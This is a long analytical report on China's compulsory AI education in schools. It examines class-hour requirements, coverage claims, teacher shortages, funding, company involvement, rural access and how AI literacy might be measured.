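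Beijing's minimum of eight class hours of AI a year takes up 0.76% of a fifth-grader's lessons (8 of 1,050) and 0.67% of a seventh-grader's (8 of 1,190). Shanghai's 30 hours take up 2.9% of lessons in grade 4 and 2.5% in grade 7. Over all nine years, however, Beijing's minimum is the larger share, at 0.76% of lessons compared with Shanghai's 0.63%. By comparison, Guangdong's timetable gives 13% to 15% of lessons to maths and 10% to 11% to physical education.

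A fifth-grader has 30 lessons a week, or six a day, so Beijing's minimum is slightly more than one school day a year. That is enough time to show children what a trained program does and let them try one, but probably too little for the more ambitious goals in the Guide. Doing the exercise on sorting cats from dogs properly could easily take half of the year's AI lessons.

### A separate course or part of other lessons

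Shanghai made AI a separate course in two grades. Tianjin has also launched its own course, "Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence", according to *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (Wu, 2025). Beijing and Guangdong let schools teach AI either as a separate course or within other subjects, such as IT, science and labour education (lessons in practical skills).

The national government has encouraged both approaches. In the 2024 Notice, the Ministry of Education told schools to plan AI lessons together with IT, science, practical activities and labour to avoid repetition. In the 2026 Action Plan, the ministry and the other national bodies called for the "full inclusion" of AI education in local curricula and encouraged teachers of different subjects to cover it.

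A separate course is easy to check because it has its own name, materials and place in the timetable, but it has to take time from another subject. Guangdong limits local courses to 3% of all lessons over the nine years, or about 285 lessons, and generally allows only one local subject a term. A course like Shanghai's would use about a fifth of that allowance, and Guangdong already has three local courses.

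Placing AI inside other subjects avoids this problem, and most schools already have an IT teacher. Guangdong gives IT between 1% and 3% of total class time, mostly in grades 3 to 8, or 16 to 48 lessons a year. A school that teaches IT once a week has about 35 lessons a year and needs only eight of them to meet a minimum like Beijing's.

A school can meet the eight-lesson minimum without changing what it teaches. Suppose a fifth-grade IT teacher has always spent eight lessons on collecting data, sorting it and writing simple step-by-step instructions. These topics are relevant to AI, so the school labels them "AI education" in its teaching plan, and the children get the same lessons as last year's class. A more conscientious school might rewrite the same eight lessons so that pupils train a program and find out why it fails. The two plans could look identical to an inspector who reads only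 the lesson titles.

Local rules do little to stop schools from counting existing lessons as AI lessons. The Guangzhou Municipal Education Bureau told schools to make time for AI by combining hours already given to IT, science, practical activities, labour, and local and school courses. It did not say how much of a lesson must be about AI for it to count. In senior high, IT already includes a module on the basics of AI, so a school could meet a general requirement for AI lessons just by teaching the existing syllabus.

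Guangqumen Middle School, a Beijing school that also teaches primary pupils, shows how varied the content can be. *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025) reports that the school includes AI in IT classes from third grade and gives seventh-graders a one-term IT course on how AI works and what it can do. In eighth and ninth grade, pupils use AI in activities for other subjects, such as designing a "study companion" with generative AI. The seventh-grade course is clearly AI education. The later activities could be too, if pupils learn why their companion gives wrong answers, but they could also be ordinary subject lessons with a chatbot. The school says it does more than the city requires, and schools less interested in AI don't have to go as far.

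Hangzhou also allows schools to teach all ten lessons in a single week. Pupils could then finish a project while they still remember the earlier lessons, but they might not think about AI again until the following year. The lessons need not take time from other subjects if a school can hold them outside the normal teaching weeks. Guangdong's rules, for example, give schools two such flexible weeks, which they may use for science and technology activities.

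### What the coverage figures count

On 19 September 2025, Xinhua's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* reported that more than 1,400 primary and secondary schools in the capital had added AI courses that term. A month later, Zou wrote that these schools "will provide" at least eight class hours. In December, Wu, a professor at South China University of Technology, wrote that they had "fully implemented" the courses, which covered all 1.83 million pupils in the city.

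These figures count schools that have to offer the lessons and the pupils enrolled in them, not lessons taught, and Wu wrote only three months into the school year. If the city orders every school to teach AI, coverage reaches 100% as soon as the schools put it in their plans, even if some merely rename what they already teach.

Most schools in Beijing probably still started some AI teaching. The city published its work plan in March 2025 and a course outline in June, then gave schools 160 ready-made lesson packs, as Huang and Li reported. The minimum of eight lessons in each of 12 grades comes to 96, so the first batch alone could cover it if the packs were spread evenly across the grades. Teachers could then meet the requirement with little preparation.

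Shanghai's coverage is easier to interpret. All fourth and seventh grades in the city now have the "AI Basics" course, according to *Shanghai schools are offering AI courses*, a brief GMT8 Press news item from January 2026. This figure also counts schools offering lessons, but the lessons are a named course with a weekly place in the timetable, which would be harder for schools to create by relabelling existing lessons.

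*Beijing schools drive AI integration in education* (Yang, 2026) reported in March that, according to officials, "AI applications" had reached 87.7% of the city's schools. These applications include platforms that help teachers follow pupils' progress, so the figure mostly concerns AI as a tool. Reading it as the share of schools teaching about AI would make coverage appear to have fallen since the autumn.

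Guangzhou's history is a reason to be careful with such announcements. In 2019 the city chose about 100 schools to pilot AI courses and planned to add the courses to the regular curriculum of every primary and middle school by 2022 (Zheng, 2019, *Guangzhou schools to pilot AI courses this fall*). The city's measures for 2025 to 2027 are still meant to extend and deepen AI education in its schools, and they don't include the number of schools that met the 2022 target.

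Ted Mo Chen, chief of staff at the Chinese education technology company ClassIn, told Reuters that "implementation is all over the place" and that few of the schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively. Chen works for a company in the education market, and Reuters did not report how many schools he visited or where. But Wu, who is much more enthusiastic about the programme, also cites surveys showing that curriculum standards, content and the links between school stages vary by region.

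Chen's view is compatible with the official figures, because every school in Beijing could have eight AI lessons in its plan while only a minority teach them well. Press coverage is unlikely to show how large that minority is, because many of the schools it features are model schools. Shanghai planned to select 80 experimental schools for AI education, and Beijing had named 50 model schools by March 2026. Reporters who ask to see AI lessons tend to end up at schools like these.

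### The comparison with the United States

Several Chinese authorities have AI standards for teachers. Hangzhou published its standards along with its curriculum, and Guangdong has a similar framework. Stanford's AI Index, the source for Reuters' contrast with nonbinding American guidance, also found that the US has no such standards at the state level.

The main difference is who can tell schools what to teach. In the US, 50 states and thousands of local school districts decide, so an education official who wanted a nationwide AI course would have to persuade them. President Donald Trump's April 2025 executive order on AI education set up a White House task force and a national competition for pupils, but it did not require any school to teach the subject. In China, the Shanghai Commission could order a weekly course in two grades and have it running across the city within about a year.

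Requiring AI lessons gives China an advantage in reaching every child, though not necessarily in how much each child learns. Beijing guarantees eight lessons a year, or 72 over nine years. An American teenager who chooses a one-term AI course with a lesson every school day would have about 90 lessons in 18 weeks, but a classmate who chooses another subject might have none.

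## Teachers, equipment and money

In most Chinese schools the IT teacher takes the AI lessons, with some help from colleagues in science, maths and other subjects. Most schools attach AI to IT or practical activities because they have not made room for it in the way they organise staff and courses, according to *中小学人工智能教育发展中的“破”与“立”* (Liu, Hao and Zhou, 2026), an article on the obstacles to AI education in the journal People's Education. The article also describes a shortage of specialist teachers, a lack of dedicated money and too few rewards for teachers who take the lessons on.

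Tianjin, a province-level city near Beijing, ran into this shortage when it made AI compulsory in grades 4 and 8 in autumn 2025, with 30 class hours a year in each. The city's academy of educational sciences surveyed primary and junior high schools there, and 74.9% of responses mentioned a lack of teachers, more than any other problem. The result appears in *打造跨学科人工智能教育教师队伍*, an article on building a teaching force from several subjects by Gao (2025), who helps run the academy's information centre. The article doesn't give the number of responses, but Gao works for the city and had more reason to play the shortage down than to exaggerate it. A remote county would probably find it harder to get teachers than Tianjin does.

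The national statistics that China Education Daily (2026) printed in *“数”说中国基础教育* don't include the number of AI teachers. The education ministry counts 15.77 million teachers from kindergarten to senior high and reports that the number of arts teachers has risen by more than 60% since 2012.

China would need roughly 89,000 full-time AI teachers, little more than half a percent of its present teaching force, if every class had Beijing's minimum of eight AI lessons a year. The same statistics put 157 million pupils in compulsory schooling and just over 30 million in general senior high schools, or about 187 million in all. The estimate assumes classes of 40 and full-time teachers who each give 12 lessons a week for 35 weeks.

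Most schools would have too few AI lessons to justify hiring a specialist. A village primary school with six classes would need 48 lessons a year, or fewer than two a week, and even a school with 24 classes would need less than half a full-time post. Using existing staff is therefore sensible as well as cheap for most schools, and the quality of AI education depends largely on how well those teachers understand the subject.

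### Retraining, recruitment and a new degree

In the 2024 Notice, China's Ministry of Education encouraged schools and local governments to recruit AI teachers, retrain teachers of other subjects, and bring in part-time staff from universities, research institutes and technology companies. It also encouraged universities to create degrees in AI education.

Tianjin relies mainly on retraining. According to Gao, many of its AI teachers also teach Chinese, maths, physics or science. The city trains a core group of "seed teachers", the districts train everyone who teaches the course, and schools hold joint lesson planning. Each school must name one person to lead the course. Teachers get a pack with unit plans, slides, short videos and assessment tools. The city also recognises cross-subject teaching when it awards professional titles, which affect teachers' careers.

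Gao writes that these packs let teachers with no background in AI handle the course with ease, but offers no evidence from observed lessons. The claim is plausible for a lesson that goes to plan. A teacher could use ready-made slides to show a class why a program confuses cats with dogs. Helping a pupil whose program still fails after more training pictures would be harder, because the slides can't cover every mistake a child might make.

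Xinhua presents cross-subject teaching as a national approach and quotes Guan Bo, a researcher in Guangxi, who calls it a practical way to start teaching AI literacy. In one example, a junior high physics class builds a small self-driving vehicle and learns how sensors and controllers let it respond to its surroundings. A physics teacher is well placed to explain the sensors, but may not know enough about how a program is trained to teach that too.

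National AI training has reached only a small share of China's 15.77 million teachers. By July 2026, "hundreds of thousands" of heads and teachers had completed courses on AI, according to China Education Daily. Even 900,000 would be under 6% of the total. On 4 September, Wang Lei, who heads the education ministry's department for teachers, announced AI-literacy training for all teachers (Cheng, 2026, *教育部：将实施“人工智能+教师发展”行动*).

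Training every teacher will not necessarily produce more people who can teach about AI. Wang described AI as an aid to teachers' professional growth, which suggests that the training is about using AI well. A history teacher might learn to check a chatbot's dates and prepare worksheets faster, but still be unable to explain what training data is. Official totals count both courses on using AI and courses on teaching it as "AI training", so a rise in the number of trained teachers is weak evidence that more of them can teach AI lessons.

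The promises in the 2026 Action Plan have the same problem. The ministry and four other national bodies said they would write standards for teachers' AI literacy, add AI to the teacher qualification exam and encourage localities to test teachers on a large scale, but they gave no dates. The exam will affect only people entering the profession, including those who will teach maths or music rather than AI. It may raise teachers' general level of AI literacy over a decade, but it can't do much by 2030.

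The ministry approved AI education, an undergraduate major designed for specialists, in 2025, and the first students arrived in autumn 2026. In *北师大、北理工、首师大开设这一专业，今年首届招生*, the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) listed planned intakes of about 15 students at Beijing Normal University, 20 at Capital Normal University, 30 at Qingdao University and 40 at South China Normal University, or about 105 in total. Beijing Institute of Technology and Northeast Normal University also offer the major, but Qianlong gives no number for either.

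Students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, the target year. If all 105 went to teach in Beijing, they would cover fewer than a tenth of the city's schools, but many will do something else. Beijing Normal lets its students begin graduate courses in the fourth year. A Capital Normal official told applicants that they could also work in museums, children's activity centres or education technology companies.

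For *“人工智能教育”学什么？怎么学？*, Lin (2026) sat in on the first class of the AI education major at Beijing Normal. The students' main project for the term is to design one AI lesson for a school stage, including the plan, slides and practical tools. Their degree also covers mathematics, machine learning and lesson design. One student asked whether they would be teaching AI to pupils or using it to help teachers teach, and Lu Yu, who runs the course, said both. That breadth makes sense for a degree, but some graduates may spend their careers helping colleagues use AI in other subjects instead of teaching it themselves.

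Part-time staff from companies could start much sooner than graduates, and they know current tools better than most teachers do. But AI companies cluster in large cities, where schools already have the widest choice of staff, and county towns without such companies have no one to recruit this way.

### What a school without a specialist can use

The main substitute for a specialist is the national platform, the state website that supplies lessons and teaching materials to all schools. The ministry ordered an AI education section for the platform in the 2024 Notice, and the five bodies promised in the 2026 Action Plan to help rural and remote schools use national platforms for their AI courses. By July 2026 the state's smart education platforms had more than 1,000 AI courses, according to China Education Daily. That total doesn't show how many of the courses suit a ten-year-old or how many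 schools use them.

The platform also mixes lessons about AI with AI tools. Xinhua's *AI时代，老师为何不可替代* (2026), a discussion of why teachers remain necessary, describes a maths helper in the AI section's "testing ground" that solves problems and explains the steps. A pupil who uses it gets help with maths, but would need a lesson on how the helper works and when it goes wrong to learn something about AI. Even hundreds of millions of visits to the AI section would therefore be a poor measure of AI education.

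Schools have had more structured material since May 2026, when the authorities released an AI literacy handbook and a course called "Ten Lectures and 100 Questions on AI Literacy". Universities, schools and technology companies worked on both, according to Man's Macao Magazine article *The silicon blackboard*. The handbook has separate volumes for lower primary, upper primary, junior high and senior high pupils. Having two primary volumes helps teachers because the Curriculum Guide treats primary school as a single stage. The youngest children get illustrated stories, and older primary pupils get simple problems to solve.

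The ministry told urban and rural schools to form pairs and share teaching experience. It also told local education departments to use money and preferential policies to bring AI teachers to rural schools, and to connect urban and rural classes online. But it set no minimum number of visits or shared lessons, so two schools could comply by signing an agreement and exchanging a few slides.

The ministry's plan for equipment also depends on sharing. It told local governments to distribute AI laboratories evenly and to upgrade existing rooms before building new ones, and it asked universities, institutes and companies to open their laboratories to pupils. It also wants "AI education bases" set up in batches and a regular supply of new teaching materials for the national platform. A city school can use a nearby laboratory several times a term, but a mountain school might manage only one trip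 a year, which is too little for a course.

The ministry asked less of rural schools from the start. It told education departments to help these schools offer AI topics that combine several subjects, "or provide access to high-quality teaching resources through online education and other means". The second option allows a rural school to follow the Notice by showing pupils online videos.

### Seventeen cents or $444 a pupil

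Reuters reviewed procurement records in which authorities committed at least $31 million in a year to AI classroom equipment, training and teaching platforms, or about 17 cents for each of 187 million pupils. Reuters also cites the consultancy iResearch, which put 2025 spending on the digitalisation of education at just under $83 billion, or about $444 a pupil.

The iResearch figure of $83 billion covers education in general, so it should be divided among all students, not just school pupils. China had 280.4 million students at all levels in 2025, according to Guangming Daily's *从数据解码教育发展* (2026), a summary of official statistics. That works out to $296 per student. Xinhua gives the iResearch estimate as 551.5 billion yuan (about 1,970 yuan per student), which it converts to $81.3 billion, probably at a different exchange rate.

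Even with the right number of students, the two totals measure different things. The $31 million is a minimum based on the records reporters found. Reuters says the true figure is probably far higher, because the spending is spread across thousands of local budgets and there is no official total. The $83 billion is a consultancy's estimate of all digital spending in education. China's earlier digitalisation programmes paid for broadband, interactive whiteboards and digital textbooks, according to Man. Some spending of this kind, such as a new whiteboard in a university lecture hall, is unrelated to teaching children about AI.

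iResearch also reported that generative AI projects made up 46% of AI education procurement, which is only part of the $83 billion. It did not estimate generative AI's share of the full amount.

Neither total shows what China spends on AI lessons. The $31 million includes platforms that may teach maths or English, and equipment purchases leave out teachers' salaries. Purchases are also a poor guide to how much teaching takes place. A county could appear to spend nothing while its IT teachers give eight good lessons with paper, old computers and free software, or it could buy an expensive AI laboratory and leave it locked for most of the week. Counts of lessons and trained teachers have faults too, but they would be better evidence than procurement.

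Funding remains a local problem. Liu, Hao and Zhou want provincial governments to lead the search for more money and equipment, including from universities and research institutes.

### What companies supply and gain

In the 2024 Notice, the ministry gave companies a role in almost every area of AI education. It wants them to help develop courses, build and open laboratories, and lend staff as part-time teachers. It also told local education departments to include companies in the groups that plan, coordinate and evaluate AI education. A company could therefore help decide what a county's schools need and also sell them the products to meet that need. The Notice contains no rule to prevent this.

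Alibaba, the technology group that develops the Qwen models, is involved in several ways. A spokesperson told Reuters that students can use AI tools and learn about AI directly through the company's open-source models and its Cloud for Youth Programme. Schools also use Qwen models to produce teaching material, and Qwen's charity arm has published research on rural pupils.

Free tools and courses are valuable to a school with no budget. They also bring Alibaba young users who may keep using its products as adults, and schools that may later pay for more. Lessons built around a single company's chatbot could teach children how to use that product rather than how such systems work. A sensible teacher would have pupils put the same question to two companies' models and compare the answers, but a company has little reason to suggest this.

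Families pay for AI education too. Bookings for AI-themed study tours rose by 370% in the summer of 2026, according to figures from the travel platform Ctrip that Xinhua reported. The percentage doesn't show how many children went, and it could be large because there were few bookings before.

The state wants local authorities and schools to share AI systems rather than each commission their own. In the 2026 Action Plan, the five bodies promised to organise the development of AI models for different stages of education, so that localities and universities can build on them and avoid "low-level redundant development". They also plan to put the best AI agents for education on the national platforms and to strengthen security reviews of education models.

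These plans threaten companies that sell similar teaching platforms county by county. If a county can use a good national system for free, it has less reason to buy a private one. But a company whose agent the state selects could reach schools across the country without bidding for thousands of small contracts. Large developers seem better placed to be selected than small ones, since they can more easily supply the computing power and pass the reviews.

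The same five bodies encouraged governments to buy services and called for investment from companies and private capital, so they evidently don't expect a state monopoly. They also haven't stopped Beijing, Tianjin and other places from each paying for their own lessons on much the same topics. Some local variety is useful, but each city doesn't need its own video explaining image recognition to fourth-graders.

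### From a Beijing boarding school to a poor county

Beijing New Talent Academy, the private boarding school, has little need for the national platform. It has written its own curriculum in AI, robotics and programming, and built a classroom AI model with features from popular Chinese systems, according to *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Its pupils program humanoid robots to play football. Peng Gaodi, the 13-year-old who has made more than 200 apps, built a homework submission platform and a second-hand marketplace, and pitches ideas to real investors.

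The academy has more than 2,000 pupils. If all of them paid the full fee of $39,000, it would take in at least $78 million a year, about two and a half times the $31 million that Reuters found in procurement records from across China. The comparison shows how much easier it is for such a school to hire a specialist or replace a broken robot. It is not a ratio of AI spending, because the fees also pay for teachers, meals and beds, and the $31 million is a minimum. Peng is weaker evidence, because a school that hosts reporters is likely to introduce them to its most impressive pupils.

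Competitions also favour children with this kind of support. Xinhua reported that about 170,000 pupils signed up for a national AI contest that held its finals in August 2026. That is fewer than one in a thousand of China's pupils. Liu, Hao and Zhou complain that some places have turned AI education into training for contests. A school that does this may win medals while teaching most of its pupils very little about AI.

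The best evidence on access in poorer areas is a survey of 7,316 junior and senior high pupils at more than 200 schools in 15 provinces. It found that 56.26% of schools had no AI course, although 59.33% of pupils wanted to learn the basics of AI. Qwen's charity arm ran the survey with Jinan University between July and October 2026, guided by a branch of the Chinese Society of Education. Qin (2026) reported the results in *首份县域学生AI素养实证发布报告* for the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News.

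The 56.26% almost certainly comes from pupils' answers rather than a count of schools, since no whole number of schools out of two hundred-odd gives that percentage. Many schools teach AI inside IT lessons, so a pupil who spent three weeks of IT sorting pictures with a trained program might truthfully answer that the school has no AI course. Other pupils may not know what their school offers to other grades. The survey therefore probably overstates how many schools teach nothing about AI.

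The sample also concentrated on counties that the state has chosen for help with rural development, so it describes poorer areas rather than the whole countryside. It had no urban group for comparison. Comparing the survey with Beijing's claim that all its schools offer AI lessons would not show the size of the urban-rural gap, because the survey questioned pupils and the claim comes from officials. Alibaba also has an interest in the finding, because a shortage of courses is a reason to adopt the kind of free tools and materials it provides.

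Even if a third of the pupils who reported no AI course were wrong, more than a third of the sample would still lack one, less than four years before the deadline. Families are unlikely to make up for the missing lessons. In the same survey, 32.12% of pupils said their parents knew little about AI and didn't mind whether their children used it, and 24.35% said their parents were not living with them. By contrast, a child in Beijing whose school teaches AI badly may have a parent who can explain it or pay for a class.

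Supporters of the national platform reasonably reply that online lessons can reach places where specialists will not go. A village school that can't recruit a machine-learning graduate for two lessons a week can still show a well-made video right away, at almost no cost. Yi Dai, an assistant professor at the City University of Macau, compares the Action Plan to China's twentieth-century campaigns against illiteracy and told Man that the plan aims to give pupils in poorly resourced regions the same opportunities as those in major cities. Schools can also teach the basic ideas of AI without robots or flight simulators, as the exercise on sorting cats from dogs shows.

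The reply works best for explanations and simple exercises, and less well for projects, where pupils need someone to see why their program fails and suggest what to try next. More than half of the surveyed pupils reported having no AI courses at school, even though the platform already offered them. The survey doesn't show whether their schools lacked equipment, time or a willing teacher, but having lessons online was clearly not enough.

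Online materials would probably help most where a local teacher has learned how to use them. Du Dewen teaches IT at a boarding primary school in Gangcha, a county in the north-western province of Qinghai. In September 2026 he attended the first AI education class at Beijing Normal, where he was training under a state programme for professionals from Tibetan areas. He told Lin that children in herding areas know little about AI but are very interested in it. The end-of-term assignment was to design an AI lesson for schoolchildren, which he was already doing for his own pupils.

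## How AI literacy is tested

On 16 November 2026 Reuters reported in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* that China did not yet have a standard framework for measuring AI literacy. Selena Guo, a portfolio lead at China Policy, told Reuters that mature and widely adopted scoring guides for compulsory schooling "are still being built". Schools were left to experiment, which made it hard to judge whether the plan was working.

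China's Ministry of Education issued the *中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）*, an AI literacy framework for school pupils (the Literacy Framework), in a notice dated the next day. It became public on 30 November. Its 12 indicators are grouped into four dimensions (values, knowledge, skills and thinking), which match the four strands of the Curriculum Guide. Its core idea is that people should stay in charge when they work with AI. The goals for the three school stages follow the familiar progression from experiencing AI to creating with it.

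China now has an official list of what to measure, which it lacked when Reuters published. Guo's point still holds, because the ministry orders no national exam in the notice and sets no pass mark. It tells local authorities to monitor pupils' AI literacy regularly and encourages them to use practical tasks built on real problems. Even if two provinces both do this carefully, their results may not be comparable.

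### What counts as AI literacy

Modern definitions of AI literacy usually go back to *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, according to AI-SLI. The paper lists 17 competencies, including telling whether a device uses AI, understanding how machine intelligence differs from that of people and animals, and knowing about problems such as bias and loss of privacy. Since chatbots became common, most frameworks have added the skill of giving an AI model good instructions. They also now include checking AI output for false statements, which used to count as an advanced skill, among the skills every pupil should have.

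The frameworks still differ on whether an AI-literate person must be able to build AI systems. UNESCO's framework includes designing them. Digital Promise, an American non-profit, expects people to understand, evaluate and use AI, and treats building it as an advanced goal. A 15-year-old who checks every chatbot answer but has never trained a model could pass a test based on Digital Promise's definition and fail one based on UNESCO's. The Curriculum Guide is closer to UNESCO's framework because it expects senior high pupils to build simple models, so a Chinese test that didn't cover this would leave out part of what schools are supposed to teach.

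Values are the hardest part of AI literacy to test, because a pupil who reads "I use AI responsibly" knows which answer adults want. AI-SLI notes that attitudes appear in almost every framework but cause much of the dispute over whether the tests measure what they should. The Literacy Framework gives values a whole dimension, so Chinese test-writers will face this problem too.

### Self-ratings, knowledge tests and practical tasks

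In a 2024 review that AI-SLI summarises, Tomáš Lintner found 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 relied on people rating their own ability and only three tested what they could do. Hardly any of the scales' developers had checked whether their questions worked the same way in different cultures, so a Chinese school can't just translate one and trust the scores.

The table gives an invented item of each main kind.

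| Instrument | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating scale | "I can tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
| Knowledge test | A program keeps labelling cats in parks as dogs. What should you check first? (a) The screen size; (b) the backgrounds in its training pictures; (c) the internet speed | 1 mark for (b) |
| Performance task | Here is a chatbot's account of the history of a bridge, with one wrong date, and two reliable sources. Correct the account and explain your changes. | 2 marks for finding the error, 2 for citing the source that proves it, 1 for the right date, 1 for leaving the true statements alone |

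Suppose a 14-year-old rates herself 5 on the first item and chooses (b) on the second. On the third, she reads the account, finds it convincing and changes nothing, so she gets one mark out of six. Her self-rating places her among the most AI-literate pupils in her class, and her answer to the knowledge item suggests she has followed her lessons. But in the task she believed a false answer even though she had been given the evidence against it.

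Self-rating scales remain popular because they are cheap. One of them, the AI literacy questionnaire by Davy Ng and colleagues (2024), covers pupils' feelings, behaviour, knowledge and ethics. Its developers tested it on 363 secondary pupils in Hong Kong and found it acceptably reliable and valid. But self-ratings often differ systematically from ability, and according to AI-SLI the problem is worst among younger children and beginners. Groups also misjudge themselves by different amounts. If city pupils overrate themselves more than rural ones, a survey will exaggerate the gap between them.

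The best direct evidence for testing people rather than asking them to rate themselves comes from the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which Yueqiao Jin and colleagues at Monash University developed in 2024. It has 20 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers tried it on 355 university students. According to AI-SLI, the scores predicted students' performance on AI-supported tasks better than the students' own ratings of their ChatGPT skills did. AI-SLI classes it as a performance test because its questions have right answers, but choosing from a list is still quite different from correcting a flawed account. Results from university students are also weak evidence about ten-year-olds.

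Even a good short test is too imprecise for close decisions about individuals. The Monash test has a reliability of 0.80, where 1 would mean that its questions ranked people with perfect consistency. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) multiplied by the square root of 1 minus the reliability. If scores on the 20 questions had a standard deviation of 4, the typical error would be 4 × √0.20, or about 1.8 questions. A pupil who scores 11 when the pass mark is 12 might well pass a second version of the same test. Such errors largely cancel out in a class average, but they matter a lot if the score decides which school a child can attend.

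### The PISA test in 2029

PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), will include media and AI literacy in 2029. More than 90 economies are due to take part, and the Australian Council for Educational Research is leading the work. According to AI-SLI, pupils will work in a simulation of the internet, social media and AI tools, so the test can measure how they respond to a dubious post or chatbot answer as well as what they know about it.

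The test is linked to a framework that the OECD and the European Commission published as a draft in May 2025, with support from the American computing-education group Code.org. The draft has 22 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Each competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes. One of them is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output, which is close to what the bridge task requires.

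A simulation can also record the steps a pupil takes, such as whether she opened a source before accepting an answer. But a pupil may ask a chatbot ten questions because she is checking its claims thoroughly or because she is lost, and AI-SLI warns against treating frequent interaction as a sign of deep learning.

Critics think the OECD is moving too fast. An article in The Conversation (2025), *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*, questions whether the definition of AI literacy is mature enough and whether scores will be comparable across cultures. These objections are serious if the scores are used to rank countries, but much less so if a country wants to find out which tasks its own pupils fail.

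PISA will be of limited use in judging whether China has met its target. The OECD expects to publish the results in December 2031, after the 2030 deadline, and they will cover only 15-year-olds. Their usefulness will also depend on which regions take part. In 2018 mainland China's pupils came only from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, all far richer than Gansu. High scores from the same four places would show what strong school systems can do, but not whether AI literacy had become universal.

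### Measuring what a course adds

Pupils learn about AI from parents, videos and their own use of chatbots as well as from school, so a high score may not be the result of the school's AI lessons. To measure the effect of a course, researchers need to test children before and after it and compare them with similar children who did not take it.

Suppose two classes both average 10 out of 20 on an AI test in September, and only one of them then has eight AI lessons. In January that class averages 13 and the other averages 12. If the standard deviation is 4, the first class's 3-point gain equals 0.75 standard deviations. But the second class gained 2 points without any lessons, so the course added only 1 point, an effect size of 0.25. A school that tested only its AI class would conclude that the course was three times as effective as it was.

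The evidence on Chinese AI lessons is weaker than this simple design would provide. Cui, Huang and colleagues compared pupils' scores before and after their robot course, which can't separate the effect of the lessons from other causes of change. The survey of poorer counties by Qwen's charity arm is useful on access to AI courses, but a single survey can't show what the courses taught. Reuters also mentions preliminary research with mixed results, but it looks at how using AI affects children's learning, not at the effects of lessons about AI.

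Gansu will soon have a good opportunity to do better. From autumn 2027, the province will require at least eight AI-related class hours a year from the middle grades of primary school to the end of senior high, China Education Daily reported in August 2026. Officials could draw lots to decide which schools start the lessons in September and which start a term later, then give pupils in both groups the same test in January. No school would wait more than a few extra months, and officials would learn whether eight lessons are enough to make a difference.

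### How 95% coverage can mean 46% literacy

The word "universal" can describe very different results, depending on what officials count. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in 2030 95% of schools offer an AI course, 80% of the pupils in those schools take it, and 60% of those who take it pass a test of AI literacy. If all schools are the same size, about 46% of all pupils would have passed.

Out of every 1,000 pupils, 950 attend a school with a course, 760 take it (80% of the 950), and 456 pass (60% of the 760). By this test, about 46% of all pupils are AI-literate. In a school population of 187 million, about 178 million children would attend a school that offers the course, and about 85 million would have passed.

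A minister could truthfully announce 95% coverage while a critic truthfully said that most pupils had failed to reach the standard. The critic's figure excludes pupils who could pass without taking the course. If a fifth of the 240 pupils who did not take it would pass anyway, the number reaching the standard rises by 48 to 504, or about half.

The difficulty of the test matters even more. With the same schools and lessons, an easier test that 80% of course-takers pass would give a literacy rate of 61%, and a harder one that 40% pass would give 30%. A province that sets its own test can therefore double its reported literacy rate without teaching students any more, which is a strong argument for a common test.

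Current targets and results mostly concern the first step of this calculation. In Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, more than 80% of schools offer AI-related courses, according to China Education Daily. *宁波出台中小学人工智能教育行动 实现人工智能通识教育100%普及* (史 and 罗, 2026) reports that the eastern port city of Ningbo wants AI education to reach 100% at every school stage under its plan for 2026 to 2028.

### Pupils' files, national monitoring and inspections

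The official plans place AI literacy mainly in the comprehensive quality evaluation, a record that schools keep of each pupil's conduct, activities and development beyond exam marks. In the 2024 Notice, China's Ministry of Education proposed only to "explore" adding AI literacy to this record, and the Curriculum Guide also encouraged exploration. In the November 2026 notice, the ministry required local authorities to include AI literacy in the evaluation.

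The Curriculum Guide describes an "AI literacy growth file" that schools would build for each pupil using digital tools, with teachers, parents and the pupils themselves contributing to the evaluation, according to *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*. Gansu plans to add AI literacy to pupils' digital evaluation files across the province.

If a file holds a pupil's picture-sorting program, the pictures it got wrong and her notes on why, next year's teacher can see what she understood and where to begin. The file is much less useful for comparing her with a pupil elsewhere whose teacher marks more generously. Once it affects admission to a good school, families also have a reason to polish it, and a chatbot can write thoughtful notes on a project in seconds. AI-SLI suggests oral questioning and live demonstrations to check that pupils really understand. Five minutes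 of questions per pupil would expose most work that pupils hadn't done themselves, but questioning a class of 40 would take more than three hours.

Digital evaluation of pupils is also easy to mistake for a test of their AI literacy. At Jinji Central School in Ningxia, sixth-graders discuss growth reports from the school's own evaluation system, and one told China Education Daily that the data had been a reminder to exercise more. The system tracks things like fitness, homework and reading, so a pupil could have an excellent report without knowing anything about how AI works.

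National monitoring would be a much better way to measure whether AI literacy is universal. China already tests samples of fourth- and eighth-graders to check the quality of compulsory education, and could add AI literacy to those tests, as the ministry suggested in 2024. If 46% of all pupils could pass, a simple random sample of 2,500 would normally give a figure within about two percentage points of that. A real survey would need more children, because pupils at the same school tend to be similar, but still only a tiny fraction of the 187 million. No child's future would depend on the result, so schools would have little reason to drill pupils for the test. However, the November 2026 notice makes local authorities responsible for regular monitoring, and they have an interest in good results.

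Inspections put pressure on officials rather than pupils. China Education Daily reported that Gansu will count the results of AI use in education when it inspects how well local governments carry out their educational duties, and will use those evaluations when it allocates money and approves projects. A county could therefore gain or lose funds, which should make its leaders take AI seriously but also gives them a reason to report whatever looks best. Poor counties may have the weakest results and need the money most.

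Inspection criteria will shape what schools do. Ningbo promises a cycle of monitoring, assessment, feedback and improvement, but the core inspection indicator that 史 and 罗 mention is the integration of education with industry. A school that takes its pupils round an automated port may do well on that indicator, but the result would not show whether the pupils learned how machines recognise containers.

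### The exam plans in Ningxia and Gansu

Entrance exams would put far more pressure on schools than files or inspections do. Reuters reported that regions including Ningxia and Gansu plan to build AI literacy into "high-stakes school entrance exams" by 2027. The exam is probably the zhongkao, which provinces and cities run, rather than the gaokao. Reuters did not report what the exams would test or how many marks AI would carry.

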